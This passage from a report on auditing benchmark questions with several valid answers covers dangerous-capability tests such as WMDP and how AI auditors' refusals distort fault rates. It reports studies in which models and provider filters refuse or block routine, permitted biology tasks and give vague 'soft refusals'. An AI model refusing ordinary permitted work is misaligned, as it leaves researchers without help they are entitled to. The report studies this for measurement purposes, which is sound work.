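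Neither figure can be used as a rate of questions with several valid answers. Both figures combine multiple-choice questions, which are only about a quarter of the exam, with short-answer questions, which have no distractors. A second valid answer to a short-answer question is a reply that the grader wrongly rejects. Both figures also measure whether the official answer is right, and it can be right even when another option is too. They are evidence about wrong official answers in a difficult field.

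### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Some of the variation between these audits is real. People wrote most of the questions in MMLU and the medical exams for students, whereas a model wrote the options in PubHealthBench and some of those in APTBench. But the audits would disagree even if the benchmarks were equally good, because they measured different things in different ways:

| Audit | Who judged | How the team chose the items | Faults of every kind | Multiple valid answers |
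|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | Claude Opus 5.5 and a second reviewer | Mostly items that models missed or disagreed on | 125 of 612 (20%) | 37 |
| Harris and colleagues | Agency staff | Random sample | About 44 of 800 (5.5%) | More than half of the 44 |
| *Before They Can Solve* | Automated review | Every item in four components | 727 of 1,682 (43%) | Not counted separately |
| Gema and colleagues, virology only | Human annotators | Random sample of one subject | 57 of 100 (57%) | 4 |

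The four overall rates average 32%, but that mean gives 100 virology questions the same weight as 1,682 software questions. Pooling the counts gives 30%, but three quarters of those faults come from APTBench. Restricting the average to multi-answer items doesn't help, because only two audits give an exact count of them, and one of those audits chose its items because they looked suspicious.

The choice of weights can change a rate substantially even within one benchmark. Gema and colleagues found errors in more than 9% of the MMLU questions they reviewed, but from the same verdicts they estimated a rate of only 6.49% for the whole benchmark. They had sampled 100 questions from every subject, whatever its size, and the subjects with the most errors tend to be small.

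The definitions also differ between audits. The APTBench rubric tests whether another option is also correct, while Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide whether an alternative was equally defensible. The whale question, with its options "a mammal" and "an animal", would be faulty under the first definition but probably not under the second.

Finally, every judge makes mistakes, and their effect on the rate depends on the judge. If an auditor has recall R and false-alarm rate f, and p is the true share of unsound items, the share of all items it flags is

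F = pR + (1 − p)f, which gives p = (F − f)/(R − f).

The APTBench review flagged 43.2% of the questions. If it caught 70% of the faulty ones (R) and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones (f), the true rate would be about 59%. If it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 25%, the true rate would be 28%. Choosing between these figures requires measurements of R and f on similar questions. The same correction would change the medical and public-health rates by different amounts.

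To compare two benchmarks fairly, a team would have to draw a random sample from each and give both samples to the same judges with the same definition of a second valid answer. The samples would also have to be large. If 2% of the items in a random sample of 800 had several valid answers, the 95% interval would run from 1.2% to 3.2%, so a comparison of this size could easily fail to distinguish a benchmark with a 2% rate from one with a 3% rate.

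## Dangerous-capability benchmarks: question quality and limits on sharing

A *dangerous-capability benchmark* tests knowledge or skill that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological or chemical weapon. Its questions are harder to audit than medical or software questions because reviewers can't share them freely. As on any benchmark, a second valid answer makes a model look less knowledgeable than it is, but here that also makes the model look safer than it is.

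### How experts wrote WMDP

One widely used public dangerous-capability benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Its four-option questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Developers use it to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and researchers use it to test *unlearning*, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge.

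Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the writers used proxy questions, which cover a precursor to the hazardous knowledge, something close to it, or one component of it. Academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions that the attacker would encounter in the process. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality.

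Separately, the team immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then judged each biology and chemistry question for sensitivity. With advice from outside lawyers, the team also assessed the publication against two sets of US export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover many goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

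This process removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test set. Two open models with 7 and 34 billion parameters scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports the claim that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the private ones, at least with models of these sizes.

The paper's main text doesn't show that the questions have only one good answer. It describes the quality check in one sentence and doesn't give an agreement rate or mention a verdict on each distractor.

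Auditors also have to state which version they checked. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry), but the *WMDP* entry in Inspect Evals, the UK government's evaluation library, lists 3,668. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, give 1,273 for biology and 408 for chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity. Most of the missing questions are from biology and cybersecurity.

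In the larger version of WMDP, 1,090 of the cybersecurity questions ask about a piece of code or a captured network packet, and an auditor can settle many of these by running the code or decoding the packet. Practical biology questions are much harder to audit because they rarely allow such a check.

### Questions about the "best" choice

WMDP's biology questions test some *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by doing the work, such as how to troubleshoot a failed experiment. Questions that test it often ask for the best next step or the most likely cause, and experienced people can reasonably disagree about the answer.

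A harmless example from a teaching laboratory shows the problem. The stem is "The reading on an electronic balance won't settle. What should you check first?" The options are A) whether the doors of the draught shield are closed, B) whether the sample has cooled to room temperature, C) whether the sample's label is legible, and D) whether the balance displays the right date. The keyed answer is A.

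Options A and B are both real causes of an unstable reading. Moving air pushes on the weighing pan, and a warm sample creates air currents. One technician would check the doors first because it takes a second, while another would check the temperature first because samples in that laboratory usually come straight from an oven. If the stem included the detail that the reading jumps whenever somebody walks past, A would be the only good answer.

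The two technicians agree on the facts, and a web search would confirm both causes without showing which one to check first. The auditor has to ask whether there is an accepted reason to prefer the keyed answer, and that may depend on equipment, cost or habit. Two quality reviewers who trained in similar laboratories could share a habit and both miss the flaw in the question.

### Evidence on the quality of WMDP's items

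No one appears to have published a full audit of WMDP for items with more than one valid answer. Several studies that modified or sorted its questions for other purposes provide some indirect evidence.

The closest thing to a model-based review is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether removing hazardous text from training data makes a model safer. To create a version of WMDP's biology section in which the tested model never sees the options together, the team had OpenAI's o3 read each question with its options and decide whether someone could answer it without them. The team excluded 197 of the 1,273 questions for needing their options, leaving 1,076.

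o3's task was to judge the format of a question, not its validity. Its prompt doesn't ask whether the key is right or whether a second option is. The two groups add up to the full 1,273, so refusals don't seem to have left gaps, but sorting questions by format requires far less hazardous reasoning than defending or rejecting each option.

The 197 excluded questions are still a sensible place to start an audit. Many questions that can't be answered without their options ask which option is "most" or "best", and others have options that refer to each other. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, about how historians tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks, option D is "Both A and C" and the key is A. A and C both describe plausible difficulties, so D looks at least as good as the key. This single item, which the team printed to illustrate the format, isn't evidence of how common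 the fault is.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that models can often guess the keyed answer from the options alone. Three models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the rate of random guessing. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 items, compared with about 20 expected from three independent random guessers. Always picking the longest option scores 46%.

A key that is longer than the other options can hide a multi-answer item. Writers may lengthen the key by adding qualifications until it is clearly true. If a question has two defensible options and the key is the longer one, a model that tends to pick longer answers will match the key more than half the time, and the item will look sound in a response matrix.

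In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) gave eight models two questions at once, from WMDP's biology section, GPQA or MMLU-Pro, and required an answer to both. On the WMDP questions, scores fell by between 1.2% (Mistral Large) and 31.6% (GPT-4o mini) of their original value, even though a second question shouldn't matter if a model knows the answer to the first. One might suspect that the fall has something to do with faulty items. The paper's charts are inconsistent about which WMDP figures are relative falls and which are falls in percentage points. The figures given here are the larger ones, since a relative fall can't be smaller than the same fall in percentage points.

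The first of two explanations they tested was that the paired format confuses models. In an alternative format with sixteen combined options, such as "first answer A, second answer C", scores fell by 11.3% to 35.5%. Training on paired chemistry questions reduced the fall from 31.6% to 23.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 8.5% to 5.3% for GPT-4o. Showing models four worked examples made no significant difference. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore explains only part of the fall.

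The second explanation was the number of options. Ivanov and Volkov added city names as wrong answers to single WMDP questions. Going from four options to ten lowered scores by 9% to 13% of their original value, and going to 26 lowered them by 11% to 17%. Song and Park's results are a reason for some caution, because a city can be a valid answer to a negative stem.

Neither test measures whether the original questions have several valid answers. No model audited the items, and the paper reports no refusals. Extra valid answers wouldn't by themselves cause the fall, since a model that picks evenly between two good options matches the key half the time in both formats. They could contribute if a model favors the keyed answer on a familiar question but stops favoring it when the question appears in a pair. Comparing the fall on items flagged as having several valid answers with the fall on the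 rest would test this. One example in the paper could well be flagged, because it describes a colleague's preparations and asks what they "might" be growing, which, read literally, allows any possible answer.

Maintainers could also screen WMDP statistically. The necessary response data exist, because Ai2, a research institute, has fitted a form of item response theory to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks, including WMDP. Its version estimates several abilities per model instead of one, which should reduce false alarms on questions that test an unusual skill. Screening would still miss the kinds of multi-answer questions that statistical methods usually miss.

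### Two other biology benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests how well models troubleshoot virology experiments. Its writers aimed for practical questions whose answers aren't available online. Of the 279 questions, 172 need an image, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the other 107. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others.

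This format removes the usual multi-answer problem because any number of statements can be correct. In the balance example, the key could include both A and B. But a single disputable statement spoils the whole question. If each statement had a 2% chance of being disputable, independently of the others, about 8% of four-statement questions and 18% of ten-statement questions would contain at least one disputable statement.

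Exact matching also makes human scores hard to interpret. According to Ho and Berg, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Frequent disagreement with the key could explain this score, but so could scattered errors on individual statements. An expert who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, independently, would get about 22% of questions entirely right. Only the experts' answers on each statement would show whether their errors are scattered or concentrated on a few disputed statements.

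LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, is a broad set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, covering tasks such as reading figures, manipulating gene sequences and correcting protocols. In one part, ProtocolQA, models must find an artificial error added to a published protocol. An auditor can compare such a question with the original protocol, but a second answer could still be valid if the original had a weakness or if a different change would also fix the experiment.

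Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, consider VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. They object that WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz and that LAB-Bench's artificial errors may not resemble real ones. By June 2025, models had little room left to improve on either of those benchmarks, but they could still improve on VCT.

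For auditing, the ranking is closer to the reverse, because textbook facts and published protocols are easy to check, while experts are most likely to dispute the practical judgement that makes VCT informative. Ho and Berg class all three benchmarks as "publicly described", meaning that a public document explains the questions and the method, but outsiders may not have access to every item. Posting VCT's questions and answers would defeat the aim of keeping them off the internet.

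### What restricts an audit

The first restriction is export law. ITAR and EAR can apply to technical information as well as goods, and sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague can count as an export even if nobody leaves the country. The rules generally exempt information that is already public, so WMDP's released questions are fairly easy to handle. But the team's legal assessment covered only the questions as written, not explanations that an auditor might add later, and an auditor can't assume the 122 withheld questions are equally safe to share.

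Developers often keep dangerous-capability tests private to avoid revealing hazardous details and to stop models from training on the questions. Sending the questions to another company's model weakens both protections, because the text then passes through that company's servers. The developer can instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model may be worse at finding questions with more than one valid answer.

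Private tests arguably need outside review more than public ones. Ho and Berg found that published accounts of private tests often leave out details that seem harmless to publish, such as the range of possible scores. They also point out that developers have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities, because finding them brings extra safety work. A developer that audits its own questions has the same incentive when it decides which flags to accept.

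One compromise is to use reviewers who already have access to the questions. *BioEVAL* (2026), a 380-question bioengineering benchmark from a consortium of research groups, had the consortium's own experts review suspicious items after 21 models had taken the test. These included the 20 items that the fewest models had answered correctly, none of which more than three models got right. A verdict needed at least three votes, with two thirds agreeing on whether the item required a change. The team then applied the verdicts to its published results. This keeps sensitive items inside the group, but the reviewers came from the consortium and may have known who wrote each question, as *BioEVAL* acknowledges.

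Providers' usage policies can be an obstacle even when the law is not. They restrict requests about weapons, and an account that submits thousands of questions about pathogens may look like an attacker's. An auditor should therefore get the provider's agreement first. Even then, the model may refuse to answer.

A good audit can be more dangerous than the benchmark. A reader of the balance question learns only that an open door is one thing to check. A full audit record would be a short troubleshooting guide, adding that jumping readings suggest moving air, that steady drift suggests a warm sample, and that each has its own remedy. An audit of all 1,273 WMDP biology questions would produce 5,092 explanations, one per option. A proposed repair also reveals information, because it rules out the other answers by adding a detail that the writer left out, perhaps on purpose.

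### What auditors can publish

Gema and colleagues could publish all their MMLU labels because the questions are harmless. An audit of a dangerous-capability benchmark should separate the evidence that the public needs from the technical content that only the maintainers need:

| Material | Who can receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flags by subject and type of fault | Anyone | The totals don't describe any one question |
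| Prompts and code, with harmless examples | Anyone | Others can repeat the method on their own questions |
| Models' scores with and without flagged items | Anyone | Readers can see whether the faults change a conclusion |
| Identifiers of flagged items, with a fault code | Anyone, if the questions are already public | Other users can exclude the same items |
| Which options are defensible | Maintainers and approved reviewers | A second correct answer is new technical information |
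| Reasons, sources and proposed rewordings | Maintainers and approved reviewers | These may teach more than the question does |

Existing work follows parts of this scheme. Li and colleagues report models' accuracy on the 122 withheld questions without printing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues publish the full prompt they gave o3. Its two worked examples are about paper cutting and computers in teaching. In other prompts, they blank out the list of hazardous topics.

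Outsiders can't check reasons they aren't allowed to read, so the restricted record needs some safeguard. An auditor could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. A trusted reviewer could later use the hash to confirm that the record is the original. It would also be sensible to have two experts check the public summary for sensitive content, as the WMDP team did for its biology and chemistry questions.

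### What a hidden ceiling does to a danger threshold

Li and colleagues, like Ho and Berg, treat a low score on these benchmarks as good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They consider a high score ambiguous, because a model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a working plan. The benchmarks are therefore most useful for ruling out danger, and an undetected ceiling on scores makes them less reliable for that purpose.

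Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stricter safeguards once it scores 90% on a four-option benchmark. If every question is sound and the model guesses when it doesn't know, a score of 90% means that it knows about 87% of the material. Now suppose that some questions have two equally good answers, and that the model picks evenly between them:

| Share of questions with two good answers | Highest expected score | Knowledge needed to score 90% |
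|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 87% |
| 6% | 97% | 90% |
| 15% | 92.5% | 96% |
| 25% | 87.5% | Out of reach |

With a 15% share, a model that knows 95% of the material scores about 89%, which is below the threshold even though the model knows far more than the 87% the developer had in mind. With a 25% share, even a perfect model would cross the threshold only by luck. Nobody has measured the share for WMDP, so these figures are illustrations. The lower rates that Harris and colleagues found in public-health questions would move the threshold by only a few points.

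A hidden ceiling can also make progress appear to stop. Ivanov and Volkov reported in early 2025 that leading models typically scored between 80% and 90% on WMDP's biology questions. If several new models in a row scored 92%, a developer might conclude that the models still lacked 8% of the material and had stopped gaining dangerous knowledge. But if the ceiling were 92.5%, the models would already know almost everything the test could measure, and anything they learned beyond that would not affect their scores.

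Knowing the ceiling avoids this mistake and can also help detect leaked answers. *CapBencher* proposes creating a ceiling on purpose, by preparing several correct answers to a question and accepting only one. Even a perfect model shouldn't beat that ceiling, so a score well above it suggests that the model has seen the answers. A maintainer who doesn't know the ceiling could mistake the same score for real knowledge.

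Questions with more than one valid answer affect some uses of these benchmarks more than others. If a developer sets its threshold at the score of human experts on the same questions, the faulty questions lower both scores, and the comparison remains fair as long as experts and models split between the valid answers in similar ways. Unlearning experiments are also fairly safe, because a model that knows less loses fewer points to extra valid answers. Li and colleagues' method lowered the larger model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Faulty questions may have held down the first score, but they can't explain the drop.

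Developers also use more than one kind of test. Ho and Berg found in mid-2025 that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A hidden ceiling on one benchmark is therefore unlikely to determine a safety judgement by itself. The risk is greatest when a model scores just below a fixed threshold and the developer treats that score as a reason not to test further.

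## When the auditor refuses

An AI auditor may decline to judge a question because it concerns a subject such as weapons or dangerous pathogens. If the software records this as "no fault found", the benchmark looks sounder than the evidence shows, and the error is probably largest on the most hazardous topics. An audit therefore has to report its *coverage*, the share of items on which it produced a usable judgement, as well as the items it flagged.

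### Kinds of missing judgement

Several events can leave an item without a proper verdict, and each leaves a different trace:

| Event | What appears in the data | How to count the item |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | A complete reply that declines the task | Refused by the model |
| A provider filter blocks the request or the reply | A standard message, an error or a special stop code | Blocked by the filter |
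| The model gives a vague partial answer | A normal-looking reply with no verdict on some options | Unresolved, unless the other verdicts settle it |
| The provider switches to a weaker model | A complete reply, perhaps with a different model name in its metadata | Judged, but by a different auditor |
| A human expert abstains | A blank, or a note such as "outside my field" | No vote |
| The software fails | A timeout, or a reply that breaks off | Missing for technical reasons |

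A *provider filter* is a safety system outside the model that screens requests and replies. If it blocks a request, the item never reaches the model, so a low count of model refusals may only mean that the filter acted first. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI agents respond to biological research tasks, identifies filter blocks by the standard sentence that OpenAI and xAI return or the stop code that Anthropic returns. It counts a refusal as the model's own only if the model declined during an otherwise complete run.

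Vague partial answers are harder to spot. For the laboratory balance question, an auditor might write, "Draughts and temperature can both affect a reading. Follow your laboratory's procedures." This is true, but it leaves open whether either option is a defensible answer. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes similar behaviour, which it calls "soft refusals", in hacking exercises where OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b sometimes outlined a general strategy without carrying out any of the steps.

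A partial answer can still be enough to show that an item has more than one valid answer. If the auditor judges three of the four options and finds two correct, the item has at least two valid answers regardless of the fourth. If it finds only the key correct and declines to judge one distractor, the item is unresolved, because that distractor could also be valid. The software should therefore record refusals for each option as well as for each item.

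A switch to a weaker model is the easiest event to miss, because the reply looks normal and contains every verdict. The auditor's software should save the model name returned with each reply, if the provider supplies one. Otherwise, a maintainer can mix in harmless items with known faults from the same field. A sudden drop in accuracy on those items would be a reason to ask the provider what happened, though it wouldn't prove a switch.

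### How often biology questions lead to refusals

Refusals are rare when a model only has to answer WMDP's questions. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b refused eight of 1,273 biology questions (0.63%) and seven of 408 chemistry questions (1.72%). The other three models refused none of them. On private questions that Meta developed with outside experts to test practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b refused 3.75% of those with one answer and 3.29% of those with several.

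A model's low refusal rate in scoring doesn't predict a low rate in an audit, because an audit requires more than choosing an option. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that two small models answered WMDP questions with a letter but refused some of the same questions when they had to reply in their own words.

Models refuse much more often when asked to help with research. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% for some models to about 95% for another. A maintainer's choice of auditor could therefore determine whether the audit covers nearly every item or hardly any.

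Across all models, 52.8% of the replies complied fully and 30.2% refused directly or indirectly. Another 15.8% complied partially, leaving out something substantial and adding caveats. The remaining 1.3% were off topic, cut short or empty. If partial and failed replies count as refusals, the refusal rate rises to 47.3%, so two audits with identical replies could report very different coverage. Counting only full compliance as usable makes more sense for an audit, because a missing verdict on one distractor can hide the fault the auditor is looking for.

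BioSecBench-Refusal gives the clearest evidence about provider filters. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Wintermute and colleagues ran them on 16 combinations of a model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the fictional ones. Most refusals came from provider filters rather than the models. For example, the filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

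The study also tried something closer to an audit, in which the model only had to decide whether somebody should accept the task, not do it, and choose reasons from a fixed list. Filters still caused most of the refusals. In one set-up with GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model recommended refusing another 20%. Wintermute and colleagues add these together to get a refusal rate of 60%. In an audit, only the blocked 40% would be missing, because a recommendation to refuse is a judgement, which is what the model had to supply.

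These rates probably don't carry over to WMDP, because most of the tasks involve data files and several steps of analysis, whereas a WMDP question is short. But they show that a filter may block a request even if the model only has to assess hazardous material. A maintainer should run a small pilot, with the provider's permission, before assuming either the 0.6% or the 40% rate applies.

### Detecting refusals

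The simplest way to count refusals is to search the replies for phrases such as "I can't help". Weidener and colleagues did this for a small set of prompts that any cautious model should refuse. Their program searched the first 600 characters of each reply and counted empty replies as refusals. They checked it against a panel of three judge models on 150 other replies, and the program and the panel agreed on 97.3% of them. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the program missed. The published agreement figures imply that it found roughly 93% of the refusals, or slightly more.

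Phrase matching may produce more false alarms and miss more refusals in an audit. An auditor that writes "I can't tell whether B or D is better" has given a legitimate verdict of undecidable, but a crude program would match "I can't" and record a refusal. The program would also record a complete judgement when an auditor discusses two options at length and avoids the other two, if the response contains none of the expected phrases.

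A model can catch some of these cases by reading the whole reply. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) use a small model trained on human judgements of refusals to sort replies to 631 requests about toxins. They estimate that the model's mistakes change their final measure of risk by at most 1.5 percentage points. RefusalBench uses the majority label from its three judges, or the most restrictive label if all three disagree. All three disagreed on about 2% of replies, nearly always over the type of refusal rather than whether the model had refused.

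An audit can avoid much of this guesswork by fixing the format of the reply. The auditor would label every option as correct, incorrect, undecidable or declined, and a program could count the labels. BioSecBench-Refusal grades its judging tasks in a similar way, from a fixed set of decisions and reasons. Someone should still read a sample of the "undecidable" verdicts, because a model may choose that label when it is refusing. If the model cites neither a missing fact nor a missing condition in the stem, the verdict is probably a refusal.

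Technical failures also need their own label. BioSecBench-Refusal made 5,136 runs, and 509 of them (about 10%) produced no usable result. Its refusal rates count these as not blocked, which is reasonable for measuring refusals because a technical failure isn't a refusal. In an audit, however, an item without a result hasn't been judged, and counting it as judged would overstate coverage, just as it would for a refused item.

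Missed refusals lower the reported fault rate because the refused items enter the data unflagged. If an auditor refuses 100 items and the detection program catches only 60 of the refusals, the other 40 items look sound even though the auditor never judged them.

### Why leaving out refused items gives the wrong rate

Dropping the refused items and calculating the flag rate from the rest can bias the result, because refusals depend on the subject and so are not random. RefusalBench shows this with prompts in groups of three that involve the same kind of work on different proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a pathogen that needs careful containment, and one that is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. Refusals rose from the first kind to the second and again to the third. Since the task was the same within each group, the protein's risk is the likely reason.

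Multi-answer items are probably more common among practical questions about dangerous organisms than among questions about textbook facts, and an auditor is also more likely to refuse the practical questions. If so, refused items are more likely than the rest to have several valid answers. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, and refused items could instead be less likely to have them, for instance if the question writers took extra care with the most sensitive questions.

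One can still calculate how much the refusals could matter. Suppose a benchmark has N items, and the auditor flags F of them and refuses R. If it had judged every item, it would have flagged some number x of the refused ones, where x is between 0 and R. The flagged share would then have been (F + x)/N, which lies between

F/N and (F + R)/N.

For a benchmark of 1,273 items with 60 flags and 100 refusals, the share of flagged items could be anywhere from 4.7% to 12.6%, depending on how many of the refused items the auditor would have flagged. Dropping the refused items gives 60 out of 1,173, or 5.1%. This is near the bottom of the range because it assumes the auditor would have flagged only about five of the 100 refused items. If it had flagged 20 of them, the share would be 6.3%.

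The width of the range is R/N, here about 7.9 percentage points. To narrow it to one point, a maintainer would have to reduce the unjudged items to 12. Undercounting refusals also makes the audit look more certain than it is. If the detection program finds only 60 of the 100 refusals, the upper end appears to be 9.4%.

These bounds apply to the share of items the auditor would flag, not the share that are unsound. Auditor error widens the range. Suppose the auditor catches 90% of unsound items and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones. Its 60 flags among 1,173 judged items would then correspond to about 15 unsound items. If it catches only 50% and wrongly flags 1%, they would correspond to about 98. Between 0 and 100 of the refused items could also be unsound, so the unsound share of all items would be 1.2% to 9.0% in the first case and 7.7% to 15.6% in the second. A maintainer who didn't know which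 case applied could say only that the true share was between 1.2% and 15.6%.

### Authorised ways to complete the audit

An auditor shouldn't try to get a blocked item past a safeguard. Doing so would usually break the provider's rules, and would make the refusal counts meaningless. Wintermute and colleagues found that refusals vary from one run to the next, so the maintainer should fix the number of attempts in advance and keep the result of each. The refused items can then go to an auditor with permission to judge them.

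The most direct route is to ask the provider for approved access. Keeping the same model as auditor makes the new verdicts comparable with the old ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes how such access could work, sorting biological content into three sets. Models should answer everybody's questions about ordinary biology, including general questions about risky topics. Verified researchers should also have access to dual-use content, which is research with beneficial and harmful applications. The narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe should stay closed to general users, and even biosecurity specialists would need extra vetting.

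A maintainer could use the same division to plan an audit, sending ordinary items to any capable model and more sensitive ones to people or systems with the right permission. But BioTIER is a proposal, and a provider may offer less or take months to decide. Even after approval, the provider may lift only the filter, so the model could still refuse. The provider also still receives the items, which may rule out this route for a private benchmark.

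Vetted human experts are the best choice for questions about practical judgement, but they are expensive. If two experts each spend 20 minutes on an item, 100 refused items take about 67 hours of expert time.

Reviewing a random sample of the refused items is often enough. Suppose the experts spend 20 hours reviewing 30 of the 100 refused items and flag six. This 20% has a 95% interval of about 10% to 37%, so they would probably flag about 10 to 37 items if they reviewed all 100. Adding the 60 existing flags gives an overall share of about 5.5% to 7.6%, compared with 4.7% to 12.6% before the review. The sample has to be random, because experts who choose the items themselves may pick the easy ones or the ones that look faulty. The calculation also treats the experts' flags as equivalent to the model's. To check this, it would help to have the experts judge some items that the model has already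 judged, without seeing its verdicts.

Honest experts also abstain on questions outside their field. Their abstentions should be left out of the vote, not counted as votes that the item is sound. Suppose three of seven experts find a second valid answer, one finds the item sound and three abstain. Of the four votes cast, 75% are for a fault, which is enough under a two-thirds rule. If the abstentions counted as votes that the item is sound, the share would fall to 43% and the fault would go unrecorded.

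*BioEVAL* ignores abstentions and calculates its percentages from the votes cast. This method needs a minimum number of votes per item, since one confident reviewer could otherwise decide an item alone. The reviewers cast 231 votes on 40 items, with 2 to 12 votes per item. The paper still classifies every item as keep, revise or remove, even when it received only two votes. An audit of a dangerous-capability benchmark should have a fourth category for items that too few experts could judge.

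Another option is to run an unmodified open-weight model on the maintainer's own computers, where no provider filter applies. The model itself may still refuse, and a low refusal rate is not evidence of competence. Ten of the 32 models that Quan and colleagues tested refused nothing, but the share of replies that passed the study's biological checks ranged from 0% to 24.4% across those ten. The maintainer should test a local model on harmless biology questions that experts have already labelled. The local model should also judge some of the items that the main auditor judged. Without this overlap, a higher flag rate on the refused items could mean either that those items are worse or that the local model is less accurate.

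Some faults can be found without reasoning about hazardous material. A program can find identical options, and a reader without specialist knowledge can notice that the stem refers to a missing figure, that one option includes another, or that the question asks for the "best" method without saying best for what. These checks can confirm some faults, such as duplicate options, but they can't show that an item is sound, so a refused item that passes them should stay in the unjudged group.

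The last route is to screen the response matrix, which doesn't require the question's text. In *BioEVAL*, reviewers called for changes to 16 of the 20 items that the fewest models answered correctly, compared with 5 of 20 items that every model answered correctly. They saw all 40 in one shuffled list and didn't know which group an item came from. So if the auditor refuses an item that strong models also tend to miss, it makes sense to send that item to experts early. Since five of the easy items were also faulty, agreement with the key isn't proof that an item is sound.

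The maintainer should enter refusals in the matrix as missing and leave them out of the fit, because counting them as wrong answers can make a sound question look faulty.

These routes work best together. A program can first confirm the duplicates, the response matrix can then help set the order of review, and approved models and experts can judge what remains. If they judge 80 of the 100 refused items and flag 12, the audit has 72 flags and 20 unjudged items, which narrows the range to between 5.7% and 7.2%.

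### What to report by topic

One coverage figure for the whole benchmark can hide a topic that the auditor barely examined. The table below divides the same 1,273 items, 60 flags and 100 refusals between two made-up topics:

| | General biology | Dangerous pathogens | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,073 | 200 | 1,273 |
| Blocked by the provider filter | 6 | 70 | 76 |
| Refused by the model | 4 | 20 | 24 |
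| Judged | 1,063 | 110 | 1,173 |
| Coverage | 99% | 55% | 92% |
| Flags | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Flagged share of judged items | 3.8% | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Range if all items had been judged | 3.7% to 4.7% | 10% to 55% | 4.7% to 12.6% |

The auditor judged 92% of all questions but barely half of the pathogen questions, which matter most for a safety decision. The flag rate for pathogen questions could be anywhere from 10% to 55%, so the audit can't support a claim that they are sound.

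The breakdown also improves the overall estimate. If the refused items in each topic are like the judged ones, the auditor would have flagged about 6.0% of the benchmark, not 5.1%. But refusals may not be random within a topic. For example, the auditor may have refused the most practical pathogen questions, so the report should give the full range next to the adjusted estimate.

Counting filter blocks separately from model refusals helps the maintainer decide what to do next. In this example, approved access might recover many of the 70 blocked pathogen questions, while the 20 the model refused may need an expert. The report should also count partial answers, technical failures, expert abstentions and any verdicts from a substitute model. For each topic, it should identify which auditor judged the items the first one refused.

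Readers also need the date, the exact model version, the means of access, the number of attempts per item and the method of detecting refusals. Refusal behaviour can change considerably between versions, so a coverage figure from one version may be wrong for the next. Weidener and colleagues found that the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rates on dual-use and benign prompts was 65% smaller than for earlier versions.

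Refusal counts can usually be public, but the list of refused items should go only to the maintainers and approved reviewers, because it could direct readers to the questions that a safety system flagged as most hazardous. If a topic has only a few items, even its counts might identify them, so the public report should merge it with a related topic.

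## What to do with flagged questions

Once an adjudicator confirms that a question has more than one valid answer, the maintainer can remove it, rewrite it, accept every valid answer, or turn it into a question that asks for all of them. These responses affect the benchmark differently:

| Response | Difficulty | Topic balance | Comparison with old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the question | Depends on how hard the removed questions were | Shrinks the topics with the most faults | Easy, using saved right-or-wrong results |
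| Rewrite the stem or options | Can rise or fall | Stays the same if the new version tests the same thing | Needs new answers from every model |
| Accept several answers | Falls, because guessing succeeds more often | Stays the same | Easy if the maintainer saved which option each model chose |
| Ask for all valid answers | Usually rises a lot | Stays the same | Not directly possible, because the task has changed |

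For an established benchmark, accepting both answers is a good default when two options are equivalent, such as duplicates. If the stem lacks a condition, rewriting the stem is usually better. Removing the question makes sense when experts can't agree on which options are defensible. Asking for all valid answers mostly suits new benchmarks. The maintainer should set these rules before looking at which models would gain from them.

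### Removing the question

Removing a flagged question takes the least work. It is also the safest response if the flag turns out to be mistaken, because the benchmark loses only one sound question, while accepting a wrong answer would give models credit for an error.

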